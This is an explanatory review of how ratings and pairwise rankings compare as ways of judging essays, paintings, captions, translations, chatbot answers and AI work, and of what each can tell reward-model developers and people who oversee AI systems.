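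The middle column uses a more careful arrangement. For seven papers and bundles of three, the bundles could be 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Each paper appears three times, and any two papers appear together exactly once. The same arrangement with bundles of six requires groups of 31 papers.

These groups are separate, so the bundle graph isn't connected. The Borda count still does as well as it does with random bundles, because papers were assigned to groups at random. A paper's results against 30 random others fairly indicate its place in the class, even if it is never compared with the rest. This wouldn't hold if each group came from a different school or ability level.

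Other ways of combining rankings do need connections between groups. Caragiannis and colleagues tried a method that copies the order of each pair from the bundles, adds any orderings that follow logically, and fills in the remaining pairs at random. With bundles of six, it ordered 94.6% of pairs correctly from random bundles but only 72.7% from the separate groups of 31, because it had to guess the order of papers in different groups.

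The simulation assumes perfect graders, so it somewhat understates how well closed groups work. When graders make mistakes, having six people rank the same papers averages out some of those mistakes. The experiments at Patras did not compare these arrangements, so the size of the difference with real students is unknown.

### Scores and the preceding item

Scoring essays one at a time does not remove the influence of other essays, because a marker has usually just read another one. In the laboratory task that Stewart and colleagues examined, people assigned numbers to tones, and their answers leaned towards the previous tone. A marker might likewise score an average essay too high after an excellent one, or might score it too low because it seems disappointing by contrast. The laboratory results do not show which effect is stronger in marking or how large it is.

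If a good essay raises the next essay's mark and a poor one lowers it, the harm depends on the order of the essays. Suppose the mark shifts by a tenth of the difference between the previous essay's quality and the average. If the average is 20 marks and the previous essay deserves 30, the next essay gets one mark too many. When essays arrive in random order and their quality has a standard deviation of 5 marks, this adds an error with a standard deviation of half a mark. But if they are sorted by school, students at a school with an average of 25 gain about half a mark on average, and students at a school with an average of 15 lose about the same amount.

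Rescaling each marker's scores would not correct this, because it removes only the marker's overall leniency and spread. Shah and colleagues mention a related problem, that a marker's bias may change over time. Showing each marker the items in a separately drawn random order is an easy precaution against both problems.

An exam board could measure how the preceding essay affects a score by putting the same average essay in many markers' batches, after a strong essay for a random half of the markers and after a weak one for the rest. The difference between the two groups' mean scores would be the effect in marks. If scores for that essay had a standard deviation of 3 marks, about 140 markers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-mark difference.

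## Annotators rating and comparing images, captions, translations and chatbot answers

AI developers usually call a score a rating, and a choice between two outputs a preference. The experiments below compared the two on paintings, image captions, translations and chatbot answers. Most of these take seconds to judge, compared with minutes for a history essay.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

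Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings to build a standard for testing AI models that score art. The paintings were chosen from various periods and styles, and Zhao and colleagues do not describe any as machine-made. A third show flowers and birds, a third landscapes and a third figures, and five specialists judged each group.

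Each expert first scored every painting in a group from 1 to 5, in whole numbers, on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Reference paintings illustrated each score. After two days of rest, the expert compared 612 of the group's 1,225 possible pairs on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with Elo, a rating system from chess in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

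| Measure | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Correlation of each expert with the group's consensus | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| All five experts agree on a pair | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. This held in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, which have the vaguest criteria, and smallest for colour.

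The correlations are based on very unequal amounts of data, because each expert saw a painting about 24 times when comparing but scored it only once. The figures for unanimous agreement are fairer, because Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, so each comparison is matched against two scores. The experts still agreed unanimously more often when comparing than when scoring.

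Part of that remaining advantage may come from the coarse scale. Mean scores ranged from 2.30 for the most severe expert to 3.65 for the most lenient, but this difference in severity does not affect how each expert ordered the paintings. The share of 1s and 5s also varied, from 10% of an expert's scores to 81%. Someone who used only those two scores, equally often, would tie about half of all pairs, and rescaling could not break those ties. The fixed order of the tasks also favoured comparing, since the experts already knew every painting when they began to compare them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that this familiarity had an effect.

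Ratings gave far more agreement per hour than comparisons. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two experts' ratings gives a reliability of 2 × 0.621 / 1.621 = 0.77, slightly above the 0.74 for one expert's comparisons. Two experts needed about one hour in total to rate their 50 paintings, while one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons. Even at ten comparisons per painting, they would have taken about three hours.

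### Why Zhao and colleagues combined the two forms

Comparisons ordered the paintings more consistently than ratings did, but the values derived from them have no natural unit. Those values also can't show whether a landscape is better than a figure painting, because graders only compared paintings within the same group. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings.

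They chose as anchors paintings whose ratings varied little between experts and which together covered the scale. The Elo calculation then pulled each anchor towards a value that matched its average rating. A final formula converted every painting's value q into a score between 1 and 5:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−(aq + b)))

The researchers fitted a and b to the anchors. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0, a value of 0 becomes a score of 3 and a value of 2 becomes 4.5.

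The researchers checked the result by repeating the calculation with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods agreed on the order of 98.5% of pairs, and their scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The anchors evidently make the scale more stable, but this comparison doesn't test accuracy, because both methods used the same judgments and anchors.

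Comparing scores across groups is riskier. Different experts judged the landscapes and the figure paintings, so if the landscape panel was more lenient, its anchors will raise the scores of all landscapes. Experts who know both groups could have tested this by comparing a few landscapes with figure paintings.

### Eight people and ten captions

A much smaller experiment, in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked eight people to judge how well captions described images. Each person rated ten captions from 1 to 5, then chose the better-fitting caption in twenty pairs. In ten pairs the two captions belonged to different images, and in the other ten they belonged to the same image. The reference scores came from an existing dataset and were averages of other people's ratings.

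The eight people's average ratings correlated at 0.931 with the reference scores, although two individuals' ratings correlated at only 0.654 on average. In both comparison tasks, the majority always chose the caption with the higher reference score.

To compare individuals fairly, Minni and colleagues turned each person's ratings into pairs and dropped the ties.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with the reference | Average gap in reference scores | Time per question |
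|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, turned into pairs | 85% | 90% | 1.39 | 10.2 s |
| Comparing, different images | 95% | 98% | 2.57 | 9.5 s |
| Comparing, same image | 90% | 95% | 1.16 | 9.5 s |

The 95% figure is weak evidence about comparing, because the captions in that task differed so much in quality, by at least 1.9 points. The same-image task is a better match for the rating task, and comparing did better there by five percentage points. The figure of 1.39 covers all pairs of rated captions, including the ties that the agreement figures leave out. Ties made up more than a quarter of all pairs, and more than half for one person, who used only the ratings 1 and 5. Leaving ties out makes the ratings look better than they are, as it did with the scores at NIPS.

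The advantage of comparing is harder to see when all eight people's answers are pooled. The average ratings correctly ordered every pair whose reference scores were more than 0.6 points apart. Of the 14 closer pairs, they got eight right, tied two and reversed four. The same-image task had only three pairs this close. The majority vote got all three right, but that is too few to show that voting works better.

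Minni and colleagues also conclude that comparing is faster, but the difference was less than a second per question. Only five of the eight people were faster at comparing when the captions were for different images, and only four when they were for the same image. Reading takes up most of the ten seconds spent on each question, and a comparison requires reading two captions.

A companion study, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), found that comparing paintings was much faster than rating them but produced less agreement between people. Seven people rated ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and liking, and made ten comparisons. The researchers analysed only the five people whose answers varied enough. Comparisons took 10.7 seconds on average, against 27.3 for ratings. Averaged over the four conditions in the published tables, two people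 agreed on 72% of pairs when the researchers derived their choices from ratings, but on only 52%, about chance, when they compared the paintings directly.

The study is very small, with only five comparisons behind each figure for two people, and the compared paintings may have been closer in quality than the rated ones. It is still a reason not to quote the caption result alone. The thousands of comparisons that the 15 experts made using explicit criteria are much stronger evidence that comparing can improve agreement about pictures.

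### Seeing two translations and ranking them

A comparison changes two things at once. The grader sees a second item, and also gives a different kind of answer. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated these changes by using three methods:

- **Single marking:** a translator sees one machine translation and marks each error, with its type and severity. A major error usually costs 5 points and a minor one 1 point.
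- **Side-by-side marking:** the translator marks errors in the same way but sees two translations of the same text.
- **Side-by-side ranking:** the translator sees two translations and says which is better or much better, or that they are about the same, without marking errors.

Professional translators judged news texts translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. For each passage, the same three translators used all the methods. For the two marking methods, Song and colleagues compared error scores to see which translation each translator had favoured. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. The Chinese–English figures leave out one translator who marked far more errors than the others.

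| Method | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Ties, Chinese–English | Ties, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single marking | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7% | 7% |
| Side-by-side marking | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17% | 12% |
| Side-by-side ranking | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19% | 16% |

When annotators marked translations with a second one in view, agreement rose by 0.03 for Chinese–English and 0.12 for English–German. When they ranked the two translations instead of marking them, agreement fell by 0.01 and 0.12. Ranking was therefore hardly more consistent than marking one translation at a time, and any improvement came from seeing both translations.

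Showing translators a second translation helps because they often overlook errors. If both versions contain the same awkward phrase and a translator marks it in only one, that version unfairly loses a point. Among errors shared by two Chinese–English translations and marked in at least one, translators marked 27% in both when they worked on one translation at a time and 68% when they worked on the two side by side. For English–German, the share rose from 45% to 79%.

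Some of this gain probably has another cause. Song and colleagues found that consistency also rose for pairs of systems that had never appeared side by side, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. They suggest that seeing translations side by side made translators more alert to errors in general. But the single marking took place in 2023 for a different project, and the other methods followed in 2024, so the translators may instead have had more experience or remembered some texts. If such general effects were equally strong whether or not a pair had appeared side by side, only about half of the gain came directly from seeing the two translations together. The timing could also have affected the agreement figures.

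Ranking produced higher agreement than single marking on short passages, but not on long ones. For the shortest third of the Chinese–English passages, with about 13 words each, agreement was 0.30 for ranking and 0.22 for single marking. For the shortest English–German passages, it was 0.31 and 0.19. The two methods were nearly equal on the longest Chinese–English passages (0.21 and 0.20), and ranking did worse on the longest English–German ones, with about 129 words (0.16 and 0.23). These figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 74 passages, but they fit Kelly and colleagues' concern that comparing becomes harder when people have to remember a long text.

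The method made little difference to which translation system was judged better. Ranking and both marking methods gave the same winner for nine of the ten pairs of systems. In the tenth, ranking favoured the other system, but by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The difference was significant for eight pairs with ranking and for six with each marking method. Song and colleagues estimate that ranking costs about a third less than single marking. Ranking is enough for picking a system, but finding out what is wrong with the translations requires marking the errors.

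### Several translations on one screen, each with its own score

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) used scoring without any ranking. Professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen at a time. Each text had ten translations, nine by machines and one by a person.

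| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Difference between two annotators | Difference when one annotator repeats | Errors marked per passage | Gap between best and worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 16.5 |

The differences and gaps are in points on the 100-point scale. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations, because this took 31% less time than showing one and brought two annotators' scores closer together.

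The gains in speed and agreement are less clear than they look. Annotators marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, which itself saves time. With two on screen, time fell by 29% and the number of marked errors by 32%, so the time per error did not improve. With three on screen, it fell from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. The difference between annotators shrank by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by 17%, so annotators did not agree better relative to the differences they were supposed to detect. The order of the systems was also about equally stable when the researchers used only part of the data.

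Better instructions helped about as much. In a smaller test with one translation on screen, Zouhar and colleagues replaced the old guidelines with a tutorial, scoring in five-point steps, and a description of each score range. The difference between two annotators fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but annotators took 16 seconds longer per passage.

In their data, a better translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. This effect is much smaller than the 17 to 20 point differences between annotators, and random grouping spreads it evenly over the systems.

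Showing several translations at once had a bigger effect on the general level of scores. Systems scored 4 to 7 points higher on average than when annotators saw one translation at a time, so a project should not mix the two kinds of score. The human translation gained more than the best machine systems, rising from fifth place when annotators saw translations singly to third when they saw three or four together. The differences among these top systems are small, but a claim that machines translate better than people could depend on how many translations annotators see at once.

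A smaller study, *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), also found mixed results. When evaluators rated translations in pairs, their ratings became more consistent for one of the two systems but varied more for the other.

### Ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the best-known result on chatbot answers, which is that ratings and rankings contradict each other about 60% of the time. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 language model. They either rated single answers from 1 to 7 or chose the better of two, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each answer and each pair, and the analysis combined three of their judgments.

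The table shows how the two forms matched, in per cent of all pairs.

| | Ranked equal | First answer ranked higher | Second answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | **13.3** | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2 | **13.1** | 7.8 |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | **14.2** |

The matches, in bold, add up to 40.6%, so the two forms disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. In most of these, one form had a tie and the other did not. The two forms had different winners in 14.2% of all pairs. Ties were common partly because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a perfect 7.

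Even among pairs with no tie, which make up 41.5% of the total, the ratings and rankings gave opposite results about a third of the time.

Bansal and colleagues had 13 people give ratings and 13 others give rankings. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe the finding as a disagreement within the same annotators. Two groups would disagree to some extent even if both used the same form, so the 59.4% needs a baseline from two groups using the same form.

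Bansal and colleagues checked how often one worker's ranking matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and rankings in the table score 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, while guessing with the same shares of ties would score about 55%. So ratings matched rankings about as well as one person's ranking matched other people's. The choice between rating and ranking may still have had some effect, since the table compares two pooled judgments, which should agree better than a single judgment and a pooled one. But most of the 60% disagreement between ratings and rankings is ordinary disagreement between people, and much of it concerns ties.

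Bansal and colleagues think instead that the mismatch arises because people attend to different qualities when rating than when ranking. They report in their abstract that raters favoured dense answers while rankers preferred accurate ones. But in an example later in the paper, the rankers chose the dense answer and the raters penalised it. Such cases show that people can give sensible reasons for either choice, but not that rating or ranking pushes them in a particular direction.

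In a further test, workers saw two answers together and rated both from 1 to 7. The order implied by these ratings differed from the order implied by separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same rate as before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking causes the mismatch. Either seeing two answers together changes people's judgments whether they rank or rate, or most of the mismatch is noise that would appear in any repetition.

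### How much annotators disagree when the form stays the same

Three studies from 2026 provide better baselines, although none repeated the experiment with both forms. They used different answers and instructions, so only large differences between their figures mean much.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare the same two chatbot answers in two sessions. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had initially called the answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

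In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people judged each of 175 pairs of conversations between a user and an AI system, saying which system the user would find more satisfying or that the two were about the same. They gave the same answer for 47.4% of pairs, or 65.1% excluding ties. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with the most agreement about law and the least about the arts.

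| What the study compared | Ties | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with rankings, different people (Bansal and colleagues) | counted | 41% |
| Two people, both comparing (*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*) | counted | 47% |
| Ratings with rankings, different people (Bansal and colleagues) | left out | 66% |
| Two people, both comparing (*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*) | left out | 65% |
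| One person comparing twice (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | first choice never a tie | 68% |

Switching from ratings to rankings seems to add little to the existing disagreement. To measure the effect properly, a study would have the same people rate and compare the same answers, then repeat both tasks some days later. Researchers could attribute disagreement to the format only if ratings and rankings disagreed with each other more than either did with its own repeat.

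### Which model looks better

Bansal and colleagues also found that switching between rating and ranking changed which of two AI systems looked better. Each system produced 64 answers to a question and used a program to pick the best. One program had learned from AI-generated ratings and the other from AI-generated rankings. Human workers then judged the chosen answers to 553 questions against those of an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and rankings.

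| System | Gain in win rate, judged by ranking | Gain in win rate, judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picks with the program trained on rankings | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Picks with the program trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The gains are relative to Alpaca answers chosen at random. The system trained on rankings led by 5.9 points when people ranked the answers, and the system trained on ratings led by 0.7 points when they rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each form of evaluation favours the system trained on the same form of feedback.

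The evidence for a reversal is thin. With 553 questions, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of roughly 6 points if the results are independent. The 5.9-point lead is at the edge of that margin, and the 0.7-point lead is indistinguishable from zero. Using the same questions for both systems may reduce the margin somewhat, but not enough to make a 0.7-point lead meaningful. It is safer to conclude that ranking suggested a difference between the systems and rating did not. Ratings produce more ties, and each tie counts as half a win for both sides, which brings the win rates closer together.

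*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) gives clearer evidence that the question put to people can change the winner. It describes two search-based AI systems entered in TREC, a series of public tests of search technology. Assessors who compared whole answers side by side preferred the first system on 13 of 17 topics (p = 0.006), although it covered fewer of the points a good answer should contain. In a second batch, assessors listed the important facts from the documents before comparing the answers, and the difference between the systems was not significant (p = 0.11). The topics had also changed, so the list of facts may not be the reason. Both batches used side-by-side comparison, so choosing between ranking and rating does not determine what people will look for in an answer.

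## What rankings and scores can tell people who oversee AI systems

A company choosing between two AI models needs only a ranking. If graders prefer model A's answers to model B's, the company can choose A without knowing how good either model is. Other decisions require a fixed standard. A hospital deciding whether an AI system's advice is safe enough for patients learns little from knowing that the advice is better than another system's.

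A developer who wants to know whether a model has become worse since last month also needs a fixed reference point. Suppose 20% of the model's answers were unsafe in June and 30% are unsafe in July, and the same is true of a rival model. Graders who compare the two models each month will find them equally safe both times. The developer can catch the decline by keeping the June answers and having graders compare them with the July ones. Scoring on a fixed scale also works if the graders haven't become more lenient. A simple way to check that is to mix some unlabelled June answers into the July batch.

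### A reliable ranking of three unsafe answers

Suppose someone asks three chatbots how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, but the chatbots answer 6, 8 and 12 grams. Twenty pharmacists rank the answers, and all put 6 grams first and 12 grams last. The ranking is unanimous and correct, but it doesn't show that all three answers are unsafe.

Suppose three other chatbots all give the correct limit, one with a clear explanation, one with a muddled explanation and one with none. The pharmacists could agree just as well on that order. Someone who saw only the two sets of rankings could not tell which group of chatbots gave dangerous advice. The pharmacists' answers to a single question with a fixed standard, such as "Is this advice safe to follow?", would show the difference.

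### What a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models have the same limitation. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that get high values from it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, set out the usual way to fit one. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a value r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two values into a prediction:

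P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

With essays, a computer estimates one value per essay. Here a neural network calculates each answer's value from its text, so it can also value answers that nobody has compared. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible by adjusting the network to minimize a total. Each pair adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. If two answers have values of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen. The pair adds 0.31 to the total if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second.

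Adding a constant c to both values changes nothing:

(r(x, y₂) + c) − (r(x, y₁) + c) = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

Values of 6, 3 and 0 for the paracetamol answers therefore predict the same choices as 106, 103 and 100, or −4, −7 and −10, so the paired choices can't support a rule such as "block every answer with a value below zero". The constant added to the values can also differ between prompts, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. So a medical answer and a poem that both have a value of 3 may not be equally good.

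A developer can look for a useful cut-off among the numbers a trained network produces, but the evidence for that cut-off has to come from something other than the compared pairs.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of choosing among candidate answers that avoids part of this problem. The method penalises an answer that people disagree about by the gap between its mean rating and a more pessimistic average. For ratings of 1 and 5, the mean is 3 and the pessimistic average could be 1.7, so the penalty is 1.3. Adding 10 to both ratings leaves the penalty unchanged, so a developer can set a limit on it without knowing where zero lies on the rating scale. However, the limit applies only to disagreement, so a dangerous answer that everyone likes gets no penalty. If no candidate meets the limit, the method picks one anyway.

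### Finding a threshold with a few labels

Adding a few absolute labels to pairwise comparisons can show which answers are safe. If graders have reliably ranked 15 answers to one question from safest to least safe, a reviewer can find the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in four checks. The reviewer starts with the eighth answer. If it is safe, so are the seven above it, and the reviewer checks the twelfth next. For the three paracetamol answers, checking the top one is enough to show that all three are unsafe.

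An anchor can also show whether an answer is acceptable. Experts choose a barely acceptable answer as the anchor, and graders compare the other answers with it. If the anchor has a value of 0.5 and another answer has 1.5, about 73% of graders should prefer the other answer. The developer still has to decide how large a majority is enough, and 73% may be too low for medical advice.

These shortcuts work only if graders ranked the answers by the quality the threshold concerns. If they ranked by general helpfulness, a detailed but dangerous answer may rank above a cautious, safe one, and then no single cut-off will separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Each prompt also needs its own label or anchor, unless graders have compared answers across prompts.

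### One large improvement against two small ones

Paired choices also leave out how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models that give different answers to three prompts:

| What differs | Better model | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A critical medical error | A | 100 |
| A small improvement | B | 0.2 |
| Another small improvement | B | 0.2 |

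Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall because its advantage in the medical comparison is 100, while B's two advantages add up to only 0.4. If A's medical advantage were only 0.3, B would be better overall, but the three paired choices would be the same.

Their proof generalises this example. Two developers could agree about the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would make identical paired choices, so any training method that uses only those choices must give both developers the same model. That model would be wrong for one of them, and collecting more pairs would not help.

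The Bradley–Terry model estimates distances between answers in paired comparisons from how often people disagree, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that these frequencies can misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model estimates that the two improvements are about equally large. Most preference datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, which is not enough to estimate how often people disagree about that pair.

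Training does trade a better fit on some prompts for a worse fit on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses paired choices without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but the fit worsened for 27% of the prompts.

### Asking people how much better an answer is

To measure how much each preference mattered, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected more than 25,000 amounts, and the annotators said this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Each amount describes the difference between two answers, so it is not a score in the usual sense. The researchers then trained models to match the amounts instead of only predicting which answer was preferred.

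The main objection is that people's stated amounts are noisy and on different scales. One annotator may offer $50 for a correction that another values at $5, and nobody had to pay. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This corrects a tenfold difference in scale, but it can also remove real differences, as with Ruth and Omar's essays. For example, one annotator may have seen only medical errors worth $100 and another only spelling mistakes worth 20 cents.

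In one experiment, the amounts annotators gave helped despite the noise. Two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say directly which model they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. But each annotator's amounts only had to match their own overall preference, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether amounts from different people are comparable.

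The results from full training on the annotators' data are weaker. The table shows how often each model favoured the answer that people preferred.

| Test pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on amounts did better on important differences and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But overall, both models were barely better than chance. In another experiment, training on strengths produced 50% higher reward than training on choices, but those strengths came from an existing reward model, so they had no human noise.

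Even perfectly accurate dollar amounts would not show whether an answer is acceptable, because they measure only differences between answers. Adding the same constant to the value of every answer to a prompt would leave the amounts unchanged. Someone might pay $100 to replace the 12-gram paracetamol answer with the 6-gram one, although both are unsafe.

### Experts who ranked three research reports

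Evaluations of AI systems still rely heavily on expert rankings. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four of them with PhDs, to judge AI-written reports on computer science questions. For each of 200 questions, two experts read the same reports from three of six systems, and each awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Judging each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes.

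The two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie declared by only one of them counts as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit for such cases raises the figure to 82.9%, but it could reach only 77.5% even if every disagreement involved one tie. They may have given full credit, in which case half credit would produce about 69%.

The experiment was meant to check an AI judge that scores such reports. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving out one of the six systems raised the system-level correlation to 0.70, so a correlation based on so few systems is unreliable. Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall rankings to compare systems, not to assess single reports. An overseer who has to approve one report can't reduce the effect of the experts' disagreements by averaging over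 hundreds of questions.

An overall ranking also doesn't show why an expert preferred a report. In a smaller test with 20 questions, an AI judge assessed how completely the reports covered each question. Its assessments matched experts' overall preferences in only 25% of pairs, but matched the same experts' direct ratings of coverage in 58%. The experts also gave different weight to relevance, coverage and citations. Someone who needs to know whether a report's citations support its claims should ask graders that directly.

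### Professionals who compare AI work with human work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading test of AI on professional work, which OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of these tasks, experienced professionals made paired comparisons between an AI system's work and a human professional's, without being told which was which. Some could probably guess, since the AI model Grok's outputs occasionally included its name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three outputs per task and three people graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

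Comparing AI models with humans makes the win rate more informative than ranking the models only against each other. But work that loses to a human's isn't necessarily unacceptable, because a loss can be harmless or disastrous. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had other experts label work on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts judged about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that was catastrophic. They judged another 23% better than the human's work, and about 48% acceptable but weaker.

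GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Up to about 18% of its outputs both lost and were unfit for use, and nearly 2% were catastrophic. Readers could not have learned this from the win rate alone. These figures may also miss some unfit outputs, because nobody labelled the outputs that won, and some of those may have beaten poor human work.

Graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Agreement was highest for weaker models, but some of that agreement requires no skill. For example, GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons with human work. Two graders who picked the human's work 87.5% of the time without reading anything would agree on 78% of those comparisons.

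An automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and less on work by OpenAI's stronger models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of AI's energy use, also replaced the professionals with AI judges, and reports that these judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time. AI judges may share the same biases, so their agreement does not mean they are more accurate than people.

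AI systems have improved quickly on the test:

| Source | Best result | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| Conference poster, 2026 | Not named | about 74% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The second figure comes from the *GDPval* poster and the third from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. At a win rate of 84.9%, the remaining losses matter more to an overseer than the rate itself, which does not show how serious those losses are.

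In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results on a variant called GDPval-AA as Elo ratings: 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,760 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings. On the usual scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means its work should beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. The results include no rating for human professionals, so they don't show how often any model beats them.

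OpenAI published no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, EconoTimes reported in October 2026, but the company still uses the test for research. In December, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) linked larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 types of department in the comparison, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7.

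Other evaluators combine relative ratings with fixed standards. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that includes Elo ratings for office work. In another of the index's tests, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule, and in a third, a code change scores zero if it fails an essential check. Because the index averages these results, good scores on other tasks can hide a violation, so an overseer should look at the number of violations separately.

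### Work that graders cannot judge

Most of the grading experiments used work that the graders could understand, such as essays marked by trained examiners, so they show how the choice between ranking and scoring affects competent graders. People who oversee AI systems may have to judge work that they could not produce or fully check themselves, and none of these experiments shows that ranking makes such judgments accurate.

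Some results partly address the question. Comparing gave the Mechanical Turk workers little help on the spelling task, which they found hard. It helped the untrained pupils who judged answers about fractions, but pupils of that age have studied fractions. The Patras students' exam grades hardly predicted how well they ranked papers, but all of them were taking the course.

Hwang and colleagues varied expertise more directly. Four experts judged reports on 20 existing questions in or near their field, and five others judged reports on 25 questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. The researchers then showed both groups cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. The groups kept their own answers about equally often, but the less specialised group switched to the AI's answer more often, while the specialists tended to call the difference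 a matter of opinion.

The less specialised group's overall preferences matched the AI judge's in 65.0% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for the specialists. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 points, and the questions and one of the AI systems also changed. The experiment suggests that reviewers with less expertise may defer more to an AI's explanation, but it doesn't show whether ranking or scoring would make them more accurate.

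Ranking may not help when graders can't see an error. Suppose one answer is polished but contains a subtle mistake, and another is plain but correct. If 20% of graders notice the mistake and choose the correct answer, and the other 80% choose it 30% of the time, the correct answer gets 44% of the votes on average. In this case, adding graders makes the ranking more consistent but less accurate. A majority of 11 graders picks the correct answer about 34% of the time, a majority of 101 about 11%, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

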